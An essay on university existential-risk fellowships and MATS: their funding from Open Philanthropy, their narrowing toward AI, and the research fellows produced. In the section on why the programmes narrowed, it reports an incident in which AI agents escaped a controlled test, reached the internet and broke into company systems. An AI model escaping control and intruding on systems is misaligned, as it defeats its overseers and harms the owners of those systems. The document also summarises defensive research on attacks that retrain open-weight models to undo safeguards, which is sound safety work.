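The organiser fellowship began in mid-2022 and replaced a similar scheme at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy offered it to students and non-students who ran university groups on AI, biosecurity, effective altruism or forecasting. Open Philanthropy had also funded university groups through individuals. Its *Kuhan Jeyapragasan — University Group Organizing* describes a grant of $250,000, the same amount as the first grant to Luby and Edwards, for Jeyapragasan to travel around American universities, cover the expenses of effective altruism groups and pay their organisers.

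In December 2024, Rose (2024) announced in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that the Centre for Effective Altruism would take back responsibility for funding effective altruism groups, and that Open Philanthropy would stop paying undergraduates to organise groups part-time. Open Philanthropy would still pay for AI safety groups' expenses, stipends for graduate students, and people working full-time on student programmes.

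Rose called it a difficult decision. The foundation's surveys had found that stipends made organisers somewhat more motivated and led them to work longer hours, and that a few could not have organised without one. But other student societies rarely pay their undergraduate organisers. Rose thought that someone trying to explain an unusual idea should not also have to defend an unusual salary, so the foundation ought to be "spending weirdness points wisely". The pay had typically been $21 to $27 an hour in the United States and £15 to £19 in Britain.

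Tiku had worried that the money was too effective at attracting students, whereas Rose worried that it put some of them off.

Several people objected in the comments on *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*. One pointed out that students who need a part-time job would now have to choose between earning money and organising a group, which helps people get jobs in a very competitive field. That commenter would have kept stipends, at normal campus wages, for students with financial need. This seems a sensible compromise, and would have been easier to defend to a sceptical student than the old policy or the new one.

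Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, objected more fundamentally that if stipends were good value, dropping them to look frugal wasted money. He added that it left organisers with the odd explanation that a club devoted to cost-effectiveness had given up something cost-effective because people found it strange. Another commenter replied that this was circular, since the foundation believed stipends were poor value once it counted their effect on a group's reputation. A third added that a group trying to interest people in altruism is less convincing when its leaders are unusually well paid for work that other societies leave to volunteers.

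The replies to Habryka are stronger than his argument, because a group that exists to attract people has to count how it looks to them as part of its results. His worry about candour still has some force, because an organiser who is asked why the pay stopped has to give the real reason.

Rose insisted that nothing had changed in the foundation's view of student groups, which it still believed moved graduates into jobs with altruistic impact.

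### What relying on one funder means

Nearly everyone involved in these programmes depended on Open Philanthropy's approval, and the wording of its grants suggests that the foundation may have decided what students studied. In 2023 it paid ERA for a fellowship on existential risks in general, and in 2024 for one on risks from advanced AI. Chicago's 2025 grant came out of a request for work that builds capacity to deal with transformative AI, although the fellowship still covered other risks.

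It is unclear from the grant description whether ERA narrowed its programme because the foundation preferred AI, or chose AI first and then asked for funding. The fellows were shifting towards AI too, and already ranked it first among existential risks in the 2022 survey, months before ChatGPT came out. The foundation also kept funding broader programmes. Its November 2024 grant to Pivotal was for research on global catastrophic risks, and it gave more each year to Chicago, which had added nuclear and climate projects in 2023.

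Open Philanthropy had funded the initiative Edwards directed since before its launch, but he still disagreed with the funder and ranked climate change above rogue AI. Disagreeing was probably easier for him than for a recent graduate whose whole salary came from the grant.

Indirect influence is harder to rule out. A funder that gives no instructions still chooses which proposals to support, and organisers who want money for another summer learn what it prefers. They may never write the proposals they think it would reject, which leaves no record. Better evidence would come from applications the foundation rejected, or from an initiative that lost its funding after refusing to narrow its subject.

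Depending on one funder is also a practical problem, because a programme has to shut or shrink when that funder changes its mind, as undergraduate organisers found in 2024. The funder's mistakes also go uncorrected, since no other donor of similar size is likely to back a project the funder has rejected.

Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, was still the main known funder that year, with grants to ERA and Chicago. The funding for 2026 is less clear. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative advertised a ten-week fellowship for that summer, which drew at least 164 applications, and named no outside donor. ERA has been recruiting for a fellowship from January to March 2027, also without naming a donor. Coefficient Giving is the most likely source in both cases, judging by its past grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million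 in its 2026 round, so the programmes have another place to apply.

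## The turn to AI, 2021 to 2026

In autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, SERI started MATS, the first of these programmes to deal only with AI. MATS later left SERI and outgrew all the summer fellowships. ERA, CHERI and the Chicago fellowship gave up most or all of their work on other risks, while SERI's own fellowship continued to cover all four risks.

### MATS

Oliver Zhang and Viktor Warlop had organised hackathons and summer research programmes for SERI, according to *Viktor Warlop, Oliver Zhang*, a description of a later grant. In late 2021 they began the ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars programme, or MATS. They wanted more people to work on alignment theory, the theoretical study of how advanced AI systems might behave and how to make them pursue the right aims. To find candidates, they asked discussion leaders on the Cambridge AI safety course to recommend promising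 participants, whom they then interviewed.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger was the only mentor. The scholars worked through his reading list for six weeks, at ten paid hours a week. Each then wrote a clearer and longer version of an existing piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for discussing alignment research. Hubinger chose the pieces and judged the results, though SERI also invited readers to comment and vote. Scholars who passed could spend two months, alone or in a team, on one of the problems he had listed.

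This spared beginners from choosing a question, which SERI's first summer fellows had to do before they applied. It was also a fairly good test of whether someone had understood the research, although explaining an idea well doesn't show that a person can come up with one. SERI wanted the programme to help people move from a reading group to a job working on the problem.

Ryan Kidd, one of the scholars, had done a physics doctorate in Australia and run an effective altruism group there. He told Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the pilot ended up with five people. Kidd went to Berkeley during the pilot with suggestions for improving it, and the organisers invited him to help run the next round. Zhang soon left to help found the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, and Warlop stayed for one more round. Kidd and Christian Smith have run MATS since.

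The second round brought scholars to Berkeley in summer 2022. SERI (2022) named six mentors when applications opened. Scholars spent four weeks reading part-time, two weeks on a trial project and eight weeks on full-time research. They received $6,000 for the first six weeks and $16,000 for the last eight, as well as housing. The research phase therefore paid $2,000 a week, while SERI's general fellowship paid $750 a week that summer, which gave students who qualified for both a good financial reason to choose AI.

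CERI's fellows mostly came up with their own projects, and staff then looked for supervisors. MATS instead chose its mentors first, let them set their own admission questions, and expected scholars to start on the mentor's research before developing their own. Its organisers believed nobody yet knew which approach to alignment would work, so they supported several. They also thought mentors' time was scarcer than good applicants, and would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. In summer 2023, according to Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), one mentor accepted nobody because they found no applicant good enough.

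The programme grew quickly. The numbers of scholars in the first two rows below are from Kidd's recollection. The later figures come from a report by Rocket and colleagues, a second report by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, and MATS's *Summer 2026*.

| Round | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021–22 | 5 | 1 |
| Summer 2022 | 30 | 6 |
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 |
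| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 |

The number of MATS fellows doubled between 2023 and 2026, while the number of mentors rose more than sixfold. These figures overstate the increase in attention each fellow gets, because several mentors may share a project, but they suggest that MATS eased the shortage its organisers worried about most.

SERI's part in MATS shrank as the programme grew. By winter 2022 MATS was a joint project of SERI and BERI, the charity that handled much of SERI's money, and SERI (2022) told applicants that it could not provide funding. A job advertisement in June 2023 still used "SERI MATS", but that autumn's call for applications used "MATS (previously SERI MATS)". The grant for the winter round named only BERI as a partner. MATS became an independent charity in 2024. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures gave it about $20 million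 in 2025, roughly twice what the four initiatives and their successors had received from the same source in seven years.

In 2026 MATS began running three rounds a year instead of two. Theory, its original subject, is now one of seven tracks. The others are experimental work, forecasting, policy, computer security, founding organisations and, since autumn 2026, biosecurity, which takes the programme slightly beyond AI.

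MATS is less of a student programme than the fellowships it came from. Only 30% of the scholars in summer 2023 were students, and 13% already had a doctorate. Kidd told Haimes that MATS picks the best people, not those for whom it can make "the largest delta", or difference. He argues that strong researchers will soon supervise others and so make room for more people in the field. This is reasonable if mentors are the main shortage, but it means that MATS deliberately favours people who might have done well without it.

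### Stanford AI Alignment

Stanford's effective altruism group was moving towards AI at about the same time. During the 2021–22 academic year it invited more AI researchers to its Monday dinners, held retreats on alignment and ran the Cambridge reading course. Mukobi recalled in *The Tree of Life* that the dinners attracted students the organisers had never met, including some who had heard of the introductory course and decided not to apply. But some existing members complained that the group seemed to be only about AI.

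In spring 2022 the organisers split off a new group, Stanford AI Alignment. They hoped it would attract students who were interested in AI but not in effective altruism, and leave the original group free to discuss other causes.

Gabriel Mukobi's plan for the new group, which the Washington Post later criticised, was to start by reaching as many students as possible. Organisers would email large mailing lists, ask professors for a few minutes at the start of their classes, and hold an introductory session with free food and books before students' schedules filled up. They would then use reading groups to find out who was interested and able. Mukobi expected many students to leave at this point and thought this was better than pushing people into careers that did not suit them.

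Students who finished a reading group and seemed promising would become "Core Members". They would have regular one-to-one meetings, attend weekly working sessions where they would promise each other to meet goals, and go on retreats closed to everyone else. The group would do all it could to find them jobs in AI alignment. Mukobi estimated that an organiser working ten hours a week could support 16 people in reading groups and five Core Members, so four organisers could support 64 people in reading groups and 20 Core Members.

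Mukobi's main measure of success was how many students the group caused to take up useful careers in alignment, adjusted for how good they turned out to be. This is the right measure for a recruitment programme, and few of the fellowships had stated it so clearly. But the plan assumed that many able students would be working on alignment if they had come across it. That was plausible in spring 2022, but less so after ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation.

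Mukobi also hoped to make the group part of SERI or the Stanford Center for AI Safety, partly to benefit from their reputation. In June 2023 he added a note that the first year had gone well but had "diverged significantly" from parts of the plan, so the plan is better evidence of what the organisers wanted than of what they did. The aim has stayed much the same, since Stanford AI Alignment still lists careers first in its mission, followed by community and then research.

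### Cambridge

In 2023, its first summer under the new name, the ERA fellowship still covered existential risk in general. ERA particularly encouraged undergraduates to apply, and it gave fellows free accommodation and about £4,800 for eight weeks, a rate of £31,200 a year (ERA, 2023).

The next year, ERA accepted only projects on AI. ERA (2024) explained at the end of its announcement that it wanted to direct its resources towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology", and suggested that people interested in other risks apply to Chicago. A former research manager for AI governance at ERA found this explanation unsatisfactory because AI had already been increasingly capable in 2023, so it didn't explain what had changed.

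ERA's main reasons were that Cambridge had exceptional AI researchers and that ERA was now working closely with two university groups, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Krueger AI Safety Lab. It also pointed to the success of its former AI fellows. Four of the six whose stories it had published had gone on to further AI safety projects. ERA thought this showed that people early in their careers could achieve more in AI than in established fields such as nuclear risk or climate change.

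The former manager pointed out that the Leverhulme Centre had been in Cambridge for years. By the same reasoning, the university's nearby research centre on existential risk was an argument for studying many risks. A second former research manager, who had worked on climate change, thought that Cambridge's real advantage was bringing different subjects together, and that London might be a better place for AI governance. Fellows had often said it was useful to have people from other fields around.

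The argument from alumni was weaker still. ERA conceded that the six stories were a poor guide to how fellows in other subjects had done. The former manager for AI governance recalled that there were more AI fellows and that they were, on average, considerably more senior, some with several years of work experience. There had been only seven climate fellows, five of them in the previous summer, and by the second critic's count only three had been free to look for jobs for more than three months. The same critic said that 75% of the 2022 fellows in one non-AI subject now had jobs or doctoral places related to existential risk from AI. That group may have been as small as four people, but if the figure is right, ERA did not need to drop other subjects to produce people who worked on AI.

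The climate manager argued that AI safety had more openings for talented junior people, which was a better reason for the switch than ERA's own. Even so, ERA might not have made more difference by switching, since applicants with a background in AI might have found such jobs anyway, as a few of those it rejected apparently had. On balance, the manager thought the job market favoured the switch, but was far from sure.

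ERA has kept its focus on AI. Its mission in 2023 was to reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe, and by 2025 it was to reduce that of "catastrophic outcomes caused by AI". Its next fellowship runs for ten weeks, from 18 January to 26 March 2027, and pays £10,000. ERA offers three tracks. Technical fellows study how to test, understand and control AI systems, and governance fellows study laws, company policies and international agreements. The third track, technical AI governance, covers tools that would let a government check what developers are doing, such as hardware that can confirm how a company has used its chips.

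The likely applicants have changed too. ERA (2026) invited "researchers and entrepreneurs, including PhD students". Undergraduates can still apply, but a fellowship from January to March runs during term at most universities, so many would have to take time off.

ERA has also resumed some work on biology. It set up a separate fellowship with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub on how AI could increase biological risks, according to ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship*. The first round lasted eight weeks. The next began on 6 July 2026 and lasted ten, according to EBRC's *Internship at Cambridge Biosecurity Hub*, an advertisement for graduate students. The programme covers both natural and engineered threats but focuses on how AI adds to them.

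### From Switzerland to London

CHERI became Pivotal Research in 2024 and moved its fellowship to the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office that BlueDot Impact and part of MATS also used. Pivotal (2024) said it moved mainly because few people in Switzerland worked on global catastrophic risks. It had found that a fellowship was a poor way to build up a new centre, because most people leave when it ends after a few weeks.

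After three summers Pivotal was in a good position to judge this, but moving to London meant giving up much of CHERI's original purpose of interesting Swiss students and professors in these risks. A commenter pointed out that mainland Europe had fewer fellowships than Britain and that Pivotal would now be harder to tell apart from ERA and MATS. Pivotal largely agreed but still preferred London. Access to mentors hardly mattered, since most mentors met their fellows online.

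The 2024 fellowship covered AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity, but not nuclear war or climate change. A commenter on ERA's announcement that year had suggested CHERI to people with non-AI projects, but biosecurity was the only non-AI field the fellowship covered. By 2025, biosecurity projects also had to involve AI. Pivotal also introduced a "mentor-first" system, in which people applied to work with particular mentors, much as they did at MATS (*Applications Open*, 2025).

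Pivotal (2026) planned for about 25 fellows in its summer round on AI safety and put its usual acceptance rate at around 3%. In 2022, when it was called CHERI, it accepted about 26% of applicants and deliberately included some people who knew little about the subject. A programme this selective can still admit newcomers, but it has to turn away many more experienced applicants for each one.

In August 2026 Pivotal began a second fellowship, on biodefence, for at least 20 people. Pivotal argues that nearly all existential risk from disease comes from engineered pathogens, and that AI is making them easier for unskilled people to produce. Attempts to prevent an attack have to succeed every time, but a pathogen can enter the body in only a few ways, chiefly through the lungs, mouth or skin. Good masks, clean indoor air and early detection could therefore protect people against a disease nobody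 had predicted.

The field is also very small. Pivotal cites an estimate that about 160 people work full-time on existential risks from biology, and thinks fewer than 30 of them work on this kind of defence. If all 20 fellows stayed in the field, which is unlikely, they would increase the smaller number by at least two-thirds.

Pivotal describes biodefence as a hedge within its work on AI, not as a separate bet. In practice the fellowship is broader, since projects on protective equipment or outbreak detection need not involve AI. Pivotal also admits that AI might help defenders before it helps attackers, which would make the work less urgent.

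### Chicago

The Chicago fellowship was the last to narrow its focus. In 2024 and 2025 it still covered AI, pathogens, nuclear weapons and "risk multipliers" such as migration caused by climate change. For 2026 it asked for projects on AI safety, nuclear security or both, according to *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* (Roe, 2026). Dropping pathogens, one of its two original subjects, also changed the fellowship's direction.

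XLab's case for working on AI is that the field is young enough for a junior researcher to reach its frontier within months, and so unsettled that important questions have probably gone unnoticed. It considers the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons even more neglected, because hardly anyone knows both subjects. It also wants more work on what happens after a nuclear war begins, including nuclear winter and civil defence, so the Chicago programme still extends beyond AI.

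The fellowship offered 15 to 20 people $10,000 each for ten weeks, with a room and meals at the university, and a further $4,000 of computing for technical projects. Fellows choose their own research question and have to produce something substantial, such as a journal article or a white paper. XLab describes this as practice for leading a research programme.

The biggest change at Chicago may be in the kind of applicant it seeks. In 2022 most of its fellows were newcomers to the field, and newcomers' plans seemed to change the most. In 2026 XLab's ideal applicant already knew the field well and had "demonstrated commitment" to a career in it. That should produce better research, but the fellowship has probably lost much of its ability to bring new people into the field, which was the one thing it seemed to do better than the others.

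### SERI in 2026

SERI's fellowship, by contrast, kept its range of subjects but restricted who could apply. In 2021 it took students from anywhere in the world, online. The 2026 fellowship was open only to Stanford students, who had to work full-time on campus from 22 June to 28 August for $8,000. SERI (2026) still invited projects on all four standard risks and welcomed philosophy as well as technical and policy research.

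SERI also held a one-day symposium on 3 April 2026. The programme allotted about 90 minutes each to AI and strategic weapons, 75 to biodefence and 30 to energy and the environment (SERI, 2026), not counting an opening talk by the AI researcher Stuart Russell on emerging technology in general. Russell and the arms negotiator Rose Gottemoeller had both spoken at SERI's first big conference five years earlier. Stephen Luby helped close the symposium.

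The fellowships and MATS had by then become quite different from one another.

| Programme | Subjects in 2022 | Subjects in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SERI | Existential risks in general | The same |
| CERI, now ERA | Existential risks in general | AI, with a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity |
| CHERI, now Pivotal | Global catastrophic risks in general | AI, with a separate fellowship on biodefence |
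| Chicago | AI and biosecurity | AI and nuclear security |
| MATS | AI alignment | AI, with a biosecurity track from the autumn |

### Why most of them narrowed

Organisers most often give progress in AI as the reason for the shift. ERA cited it in 2024, and in 2026 argued that the next two to three years could be critical. As an example of the danger, it described an incident that July in which OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test, reached the internet and broke into systems at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. XLab also mentions the speed of progress. There is no good reason to doubt the organisers' sincerity, and their explanation fits the changes of 2024 to 2026 well.

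The shift to AI was under way by summer 2022. SERI had started MATS in 2021, Stanford's organisers had split off their AI group in spring 2022, and fellows surveyed that summer ranked AI as the greatest existential risk. The organisers were acting on a forecast about AI, and the technology has since advanced fast enough to make that forecast look sensible.

The best-documented cause of the turn in these early years is the organisers' own beliefs. Mukobi set out his assumptions in full, and the founders of MATS said openly that they wanted more people working on alignment. These beliefs seem to have spread as staff and fellows moved between organisations. One of Pivotal's two directors in 2024 had managed technical AI safety research at ERA. The former ERA manager who first questioned ERA's switch to AI admitted changing focus "somewhat radically" over the previous year, apparently towards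 AI as well.

Funders' priorities are harder to identify, but Kidd was frank about how they affected MATS. He told Haimes that he had tried from the beginning to work out how Open Philanthropy made funding decisions and to copy the process. MATS set up a committee of the experts the foundation would consult, and used their advice to choose mentors. The foundation liked the system and gave MATS more money. Haimes called this a red flag, or at least an orange one. Kidd replied that the foundation had discussed research topics with MATS more in the early days, but had left the choice of mentors to MATS for at least two and a half years. He added that some other funders were pickier.

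Kidd's account is a rare record of organisers studying a funder and adapting to it without instructions, but it concerns which AI research to support, not whether to work on AI. He also remembered the foundation as fairly sceptical at first, before it "woke up to AGI". If he is right, the organisers of MATS took AGI seriously before their funder did.

The evidence that a funder influenced the subject of the Chicago fellowship is mixed. The fellowship narrowed a year after XLab received a grant from a call for work on transformative AI. The timing fits pressure from a funder, but XLab kept nuclear war as a topic and dropped pathogens, a subject Coefficient Giving was still willing to fund. The clearest case of a funder influencing a programme's subject is Pivotal's fellowship, which became broader. Pivotal said its argument for biodefence synthesised other people's thinking, particularly that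 of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. One of the fellowship's mentors works for Coefficient Giving, and what appears to be the foundation's entry in GCBR Organization Updates (2026) lists a grant for the fellowship.

Alumni results are a documented reason for narrowing to AI only at ERA, and its figures could not support the conclusion. The job market behind those results probably did matter. Kidd recalled that many people moved to the San Francisco area in summer 2022 to work on AI safety, but very few found jobs because they had come about "two years too soon". ERA and Pivotal narrowed to AI two years later, in 2024. But a programme that chooses its subject by where its alumni get hired will tend to choose a field that is already growing. Pivotal used the opposite argument for biodefence, saying that the field has so few people that a single cohort might matter a great deal.

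SERI saw the same advances in AI and probably still gets its money from the same foundation, so neither can have been enough on its own to make a programme narrow. SERI differs mainly in who runs it. Luby and Edwards founded it within a centre for international security, and their work on disease and climate gave them little reason to drop the other three risks. It also had less need to focus on AI, because Stanford students who cared mainly about AI could join Stanford AI Alignment or apply to MATS.

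## What research the fellows produced

Nearly every fellow seems to have ended the summer with a talk or a poster. Fewer finished something outsiders could read, and journal articles were rare. The most substantial papers came from research teams that predated the fellowships, so it is hard to say how much the fellowships contributed to them.

### One summer's talks

CERI's 2022 fellows presented their projects at a symposium on 5 September. CERI lists 19 presentations: six on AI, four on biological risks, four on nuclear risks, two on extreme climate change and three on other subjects. Several worked in pairs, so most of the 24 fellows must have presented.

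At least five of the talks are not public, "on account of infohazards or other reasons". An infohazard is true information that could help someone do harm. That might explain withholding a talk on how outbreaks of "super pests" could damage the world's food supply, but it is a less likely reason for withholding one on how to comply with Article 15 of the EU's AI Act. Perhaps some fellows did not want unfinished work online.

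It is unclear how many of the 19 projects became papers. At least three led to written work: a policy briefing on DNA orders, a report on AI in nuclear command, and a series of forum posts on nuclear risk. None of these was a journal article, although the briefing team was preparing one. Other fellows may have published later.

This was not necessarily a poor result by CERI's own standard. CERI had earlier ranked research above training, but in a footnote to its list of talks it said its approach was more about improving fellows' skills for their later careers than about the direct impact of that summer's work.

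Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney carried out the DNA project, with Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at CSER, helping to mentor them. Official guidance asks companies that sell DNA to check orders for parts of dangerous viruses, and they examined whether the technology was good enough to do this. According to CSER, they compared checking each order against a list of known dangerous sequences with using machine learning to predict what a sequence would do. A list is simpler but may miss a sequence that someone has altered.

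Screening is also getting harder, because people can now assemble long sequences from pieces of about 50 letters, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make DNA. CSER did not report which method Pálya and Delaney preferred. The fellowship seems to have contributed a good deal, since it gave two students a summer to work together on a practical question and found them two specialist mentors.

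Peter Rautenbach, another fellow with a CSER mentor, wrote about machine learning in nuclear command systems. He focused on early warning, where states are likely to adopt AI and where a false alarm could directly affect a decision in a crisis. He recommended that states update their nuclear policies, fund more research and train operators to understand the limits of these systems. His report drew together existing literature on nuclear risk and AI safety, which is a realistic aim for ten weeks.

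### A summer spent looking for the question

Sarah Weiler wanted to "disentangle" nuclear risk, which meant working out which specific dangers it includes and what anyone can do about them. The idea predated CERI. *A disentanglement project for the nuclear security cause area* (Weiler, 2022) describes a first attempt made during an earlier part-time fellowship and includes a request for feedback, however unpolished.

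At CERI she spent about three weeks listing organisations that work on nuclear risk and sorting them by approach. She dropped the list because it did not seem the best way to understand the field, and tried to draw a network connecting the possible goals of such work. In *Cruxes for nuclear risk reduction efforts*, she explained how further reading and second thoughts led her to decide to collect "cruxes" instead, the questions people need to answer before they can choose sensibly between ways of reducing the risk.

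Weiler published the results as a series on the EA Forum, "Wrapping my head around the nuclear risks cause area". It included her abandoned attempts, which a journal would probably not have printed but which could save the next beginner three weeks of work. At least some specialists read the series. Staff from CSER and from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, later invited her to work on a joint project.

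Weiler had doubts about part of ALLFED's approach. She told one reader that preparing for nuclear winter might make people wrongly feel they had dealt with the danger, and so make nuclear escalation seem less unthinkable.

### Two papers from Stanford's 2021 programme

A project from the second summer of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) dealt with this kind of preparation. At least two of the nine projects SERI featured from that summer share titles with publicly available papers.

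One of these, *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, appeared in the journal *Nutrients* in January 2022. Pham, García Martínez and colleagues asked whether people could eat a balanced diet after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption or an asteroid strike blocked much of the sunlight. They based their scenario on a war that sends 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and assumed that each person needs 2,100 kilocalories a day.

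The team divided the aftermath into three periods of three to nine months. At first people would live on stored grain, fish and slaughtered cattle. They would then depend heavily on potatoes, with a growing supply of seaweed. Finally they would have crops from greenhouses and warmer regions, along with protein from bacteria that feed on methane. For each period the team worked out the nutrients in an optimistic diet and in one that lacked a key food.

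They concluded that people could avoid life-threatening deficiencies, though most of the diets were short of vitamins D, E and K. The worst was an early diet without stored grain, which included so much meat and fish that the protein might harm people. These findings depend on countries continuing to trade and most industry surviving, which are strong assumptions after a nuclear war. The energy target would also be too low for most adult men.

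It is unclear how much SERI contributed. The authors listed ALLFED and two universities as their affiliations, not SERI, and two of them had been publishing on the subject since 2014. A SERI fellow may have joined their project for the summer. That would explain how a student project reached a peer-reviewed journal so quickly, but it would also mean ALLFED might well have written the paper anyway.

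The fellowship contributed much more to the second paper. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sage Bergerson (2021) reviewed research on systems that observe a person's behaviour and infer the reward that person is pursuing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, a programmer specifies the reward and the system learns how to earn it. Bergerson considered the harder case of inferring rewards when several people act at once and affect one another.

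One difficulty is that people are inconsistent. Bergerson used the Allais paradox, which involves two choices between gambles, as an example:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

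Most people pick A the first time and B the second. But the second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million taken away from both options. If U is the value a person places on an outcome, preferring A in the first choice means 0.11 × U($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × U($5 million) + 0.01 × U(nothing). Preferring B in the second means the opposite. No consistent set of values fits both answers, so a system that assumes people are consistent will misjudge what they want.

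The most successful methods Bergerson found assume that people usually choose well but sometimes slip. In these "maximum entropy" methods, the probability that someone takes a course of action is proportional to e<sup>value</sup>, so good choices are common but bad ones are still possible. This describes random mistakes better than biases, which consistently push choices in the same direction.

Bergerson also judged that the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, assumes too much rationality in real people. Looser versions seemed more promising, such as the correlated equilibrium, in which players can coordinate as drivers do at a traffic light. But the evidence was mixed, since the two concepts performed equally well in one comparison on simple grid games, and Bergerson called for more tests.

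Bergerson wrote the review alone, ran no new experiments and posted it as a preprint (a paper put online without waiting for a journal) dated 6 September 2021. SERI and BERI funded it, and Tamay Besiroglu mentored Bergerson. The review is a modest contribution, but it probably would not exist without the fellowship.

### Policy work and papers at ERA

Claire Dennis had worked mostly on environmental policy before she joined ERA's fellowship in 2023. She wanted to know how the United Nations could help countries cooperate on AI. Her mentor, Carlos Gutierrez, worked with the Future of Life Institute and the OECD. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) published their answer through United Nations University that September, in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*. They called for international governance of foundation models, which are large systems such as GPT-4 that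 developers use to build many different applications.

*Towards a UN Role* was meant for a new UN advisory body on AI that was about to set its agenda. The paper is a working paper, since a journal article might have appeared too late to be of use, but the university warns that its working papers have not been peer reviewed or thoroughly edited. It is unknown whether the advisory body used it. Dennis's co-author worked at the university, and ERA also credits collaborators at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, so the fellowship was one of several sources of support.

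Other fellows that year had published less by the end of the fellowship. Iyngkarran Kumar set out the steps an AI system would need to take to carry out a damaging cyberattack, and where it would most likely get stuck. Ximena, a geography graduate, found that existential risk researchers think mainly about hazards, while disaster researchers pay more attention to who is vulnerable to them. Charlie Harrison, who studied protests against AI, was still working on three forum posts after the fellowship and planned to submit some of that work for publication.

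ERA highlights nine pieces of fellows' research on its website. Two are by 2023 fellows: Dennis's paper and a test of how well language models cooperate, by Gabriel Mukobi, who had founded Stanford's AI alignment group. The other seven are by 2024 fellows. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists 28 people in the 2024 cohort, and nine of them, about a third, wrote or co-wrote at least one of the seven. The share of the cohort with a paper is probably higher, because ERA chose which work to highlight, but some of the highlighted pieces may not have been peer reviewed.

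Pairs of fellows wrote four of the seven papers, sometimes on subjects other than those they had come to study. Tom Reed's listed project was on making language models more faithful by having them run code, and Jack Miller's was on how such models make ethical decisions, but together they wrote about how countries could verify that others were complying with an international agreement on AI. Fellows often say that the other fellows were the best part of the summer, and in this case their time together seems to have led to a paper.

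It is too early to judge the latest cohort. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists 24 projects, all on AI. Several respond to current events. One covers the lessons of recent incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems, and another covers which companies should be told when an AI agent fails.

### *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, is probably the most ambitious research connected with any of these fellowships. It deals with open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the dangerous material, but anyone who has the model can undo this with a little more training. The team tried to prevent a model from learning such material in the first place.

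The team filtered the model's training text in two stages. A keyword search first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of words linked to biological threats, such as "pathogen", and cleared the other 92% or so. The team then used a small language model to identify which of the flagged documents really dealt with dangerous biology. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

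The team then trained several models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The filtered models did badly on these questions but about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge.

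The team then attacked the models by training them on the missing biology. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps of such training, often sooner, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).

This is a large improvement, but a determined attacker could train for longer. The team thought good training material might be harder to get than extra training time, since making the original documents and test questions had cost over $200,000. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A second defence, which scrambles how a model processes harmful text, helped prevent this. No combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

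Ten people from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford wrote the paper. Kyle O'Brien, an ERA fellow in summer 2025, led the work on filtering, and Stephen Casper led the attacks. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had the original idea. ERA's fellowship paid for part of O'Brien's time.

ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists a different project for O'Brien, "Deep Forgetting", about making a model unlearn material during training. It also mentions that he had recently finished a contract with EleutherAI and the UK institute, so most of the work on *Deep Ignorance* probably took place before he arrived in Cambridge.

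ERA may have done more to help the paper find readers. In ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a 2025 fellow, presumably O'Brien, credits the programme with "a big counterfactual impact" on *Deep Ignorance* and on how the team publicised it. Advice from a research manager, visiting speakers and other fellows persuaded the fellow to focus on reaching people at the leading AI companies. An endorsement on a programme's own website is weak evidence, but this one has some support because O'Brien and colleagues thank at least five other fellows from that summer for helpful discussions.

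ERA therefore deserves some credit for publicizing the research, but little for the idea or the experiments. The publicity still mattered, because the method works only if a developer uses it before training a model, and the paper could achieve very little unless developers knew about it.

### SERI's proceedings and studies

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) has also published research that is not mainly the work of its fellows, and counting it would exaggerate what the fellowship produced. This research includes the *Proceedings of the 2024 SERI Conference*, the 2023 conference volume *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, and a Stanford Cascading Risk Study. A cascading risk is one in which a disaster sets off others, as when a war causes a famine that brings down governments.

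Another project, "Extinction Scenarios for 2075", consists of videos and narratives similar in spirit to the fiction that Luby and Edwards had assigned to their first-year class. SERI's website lists all of these under research. It lists the fellowships separately, apparently under education, which was probably their purpose.

### Forum posts and expert review

Edwards, one of SERI's two directors, disliked how much of the field's writing went straight onto online forums. He told the Washington Post for a 2023 investigation that it was "really readable writing" but lacked the precision that comes from having experts vet ideas. "There's a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out," he said.

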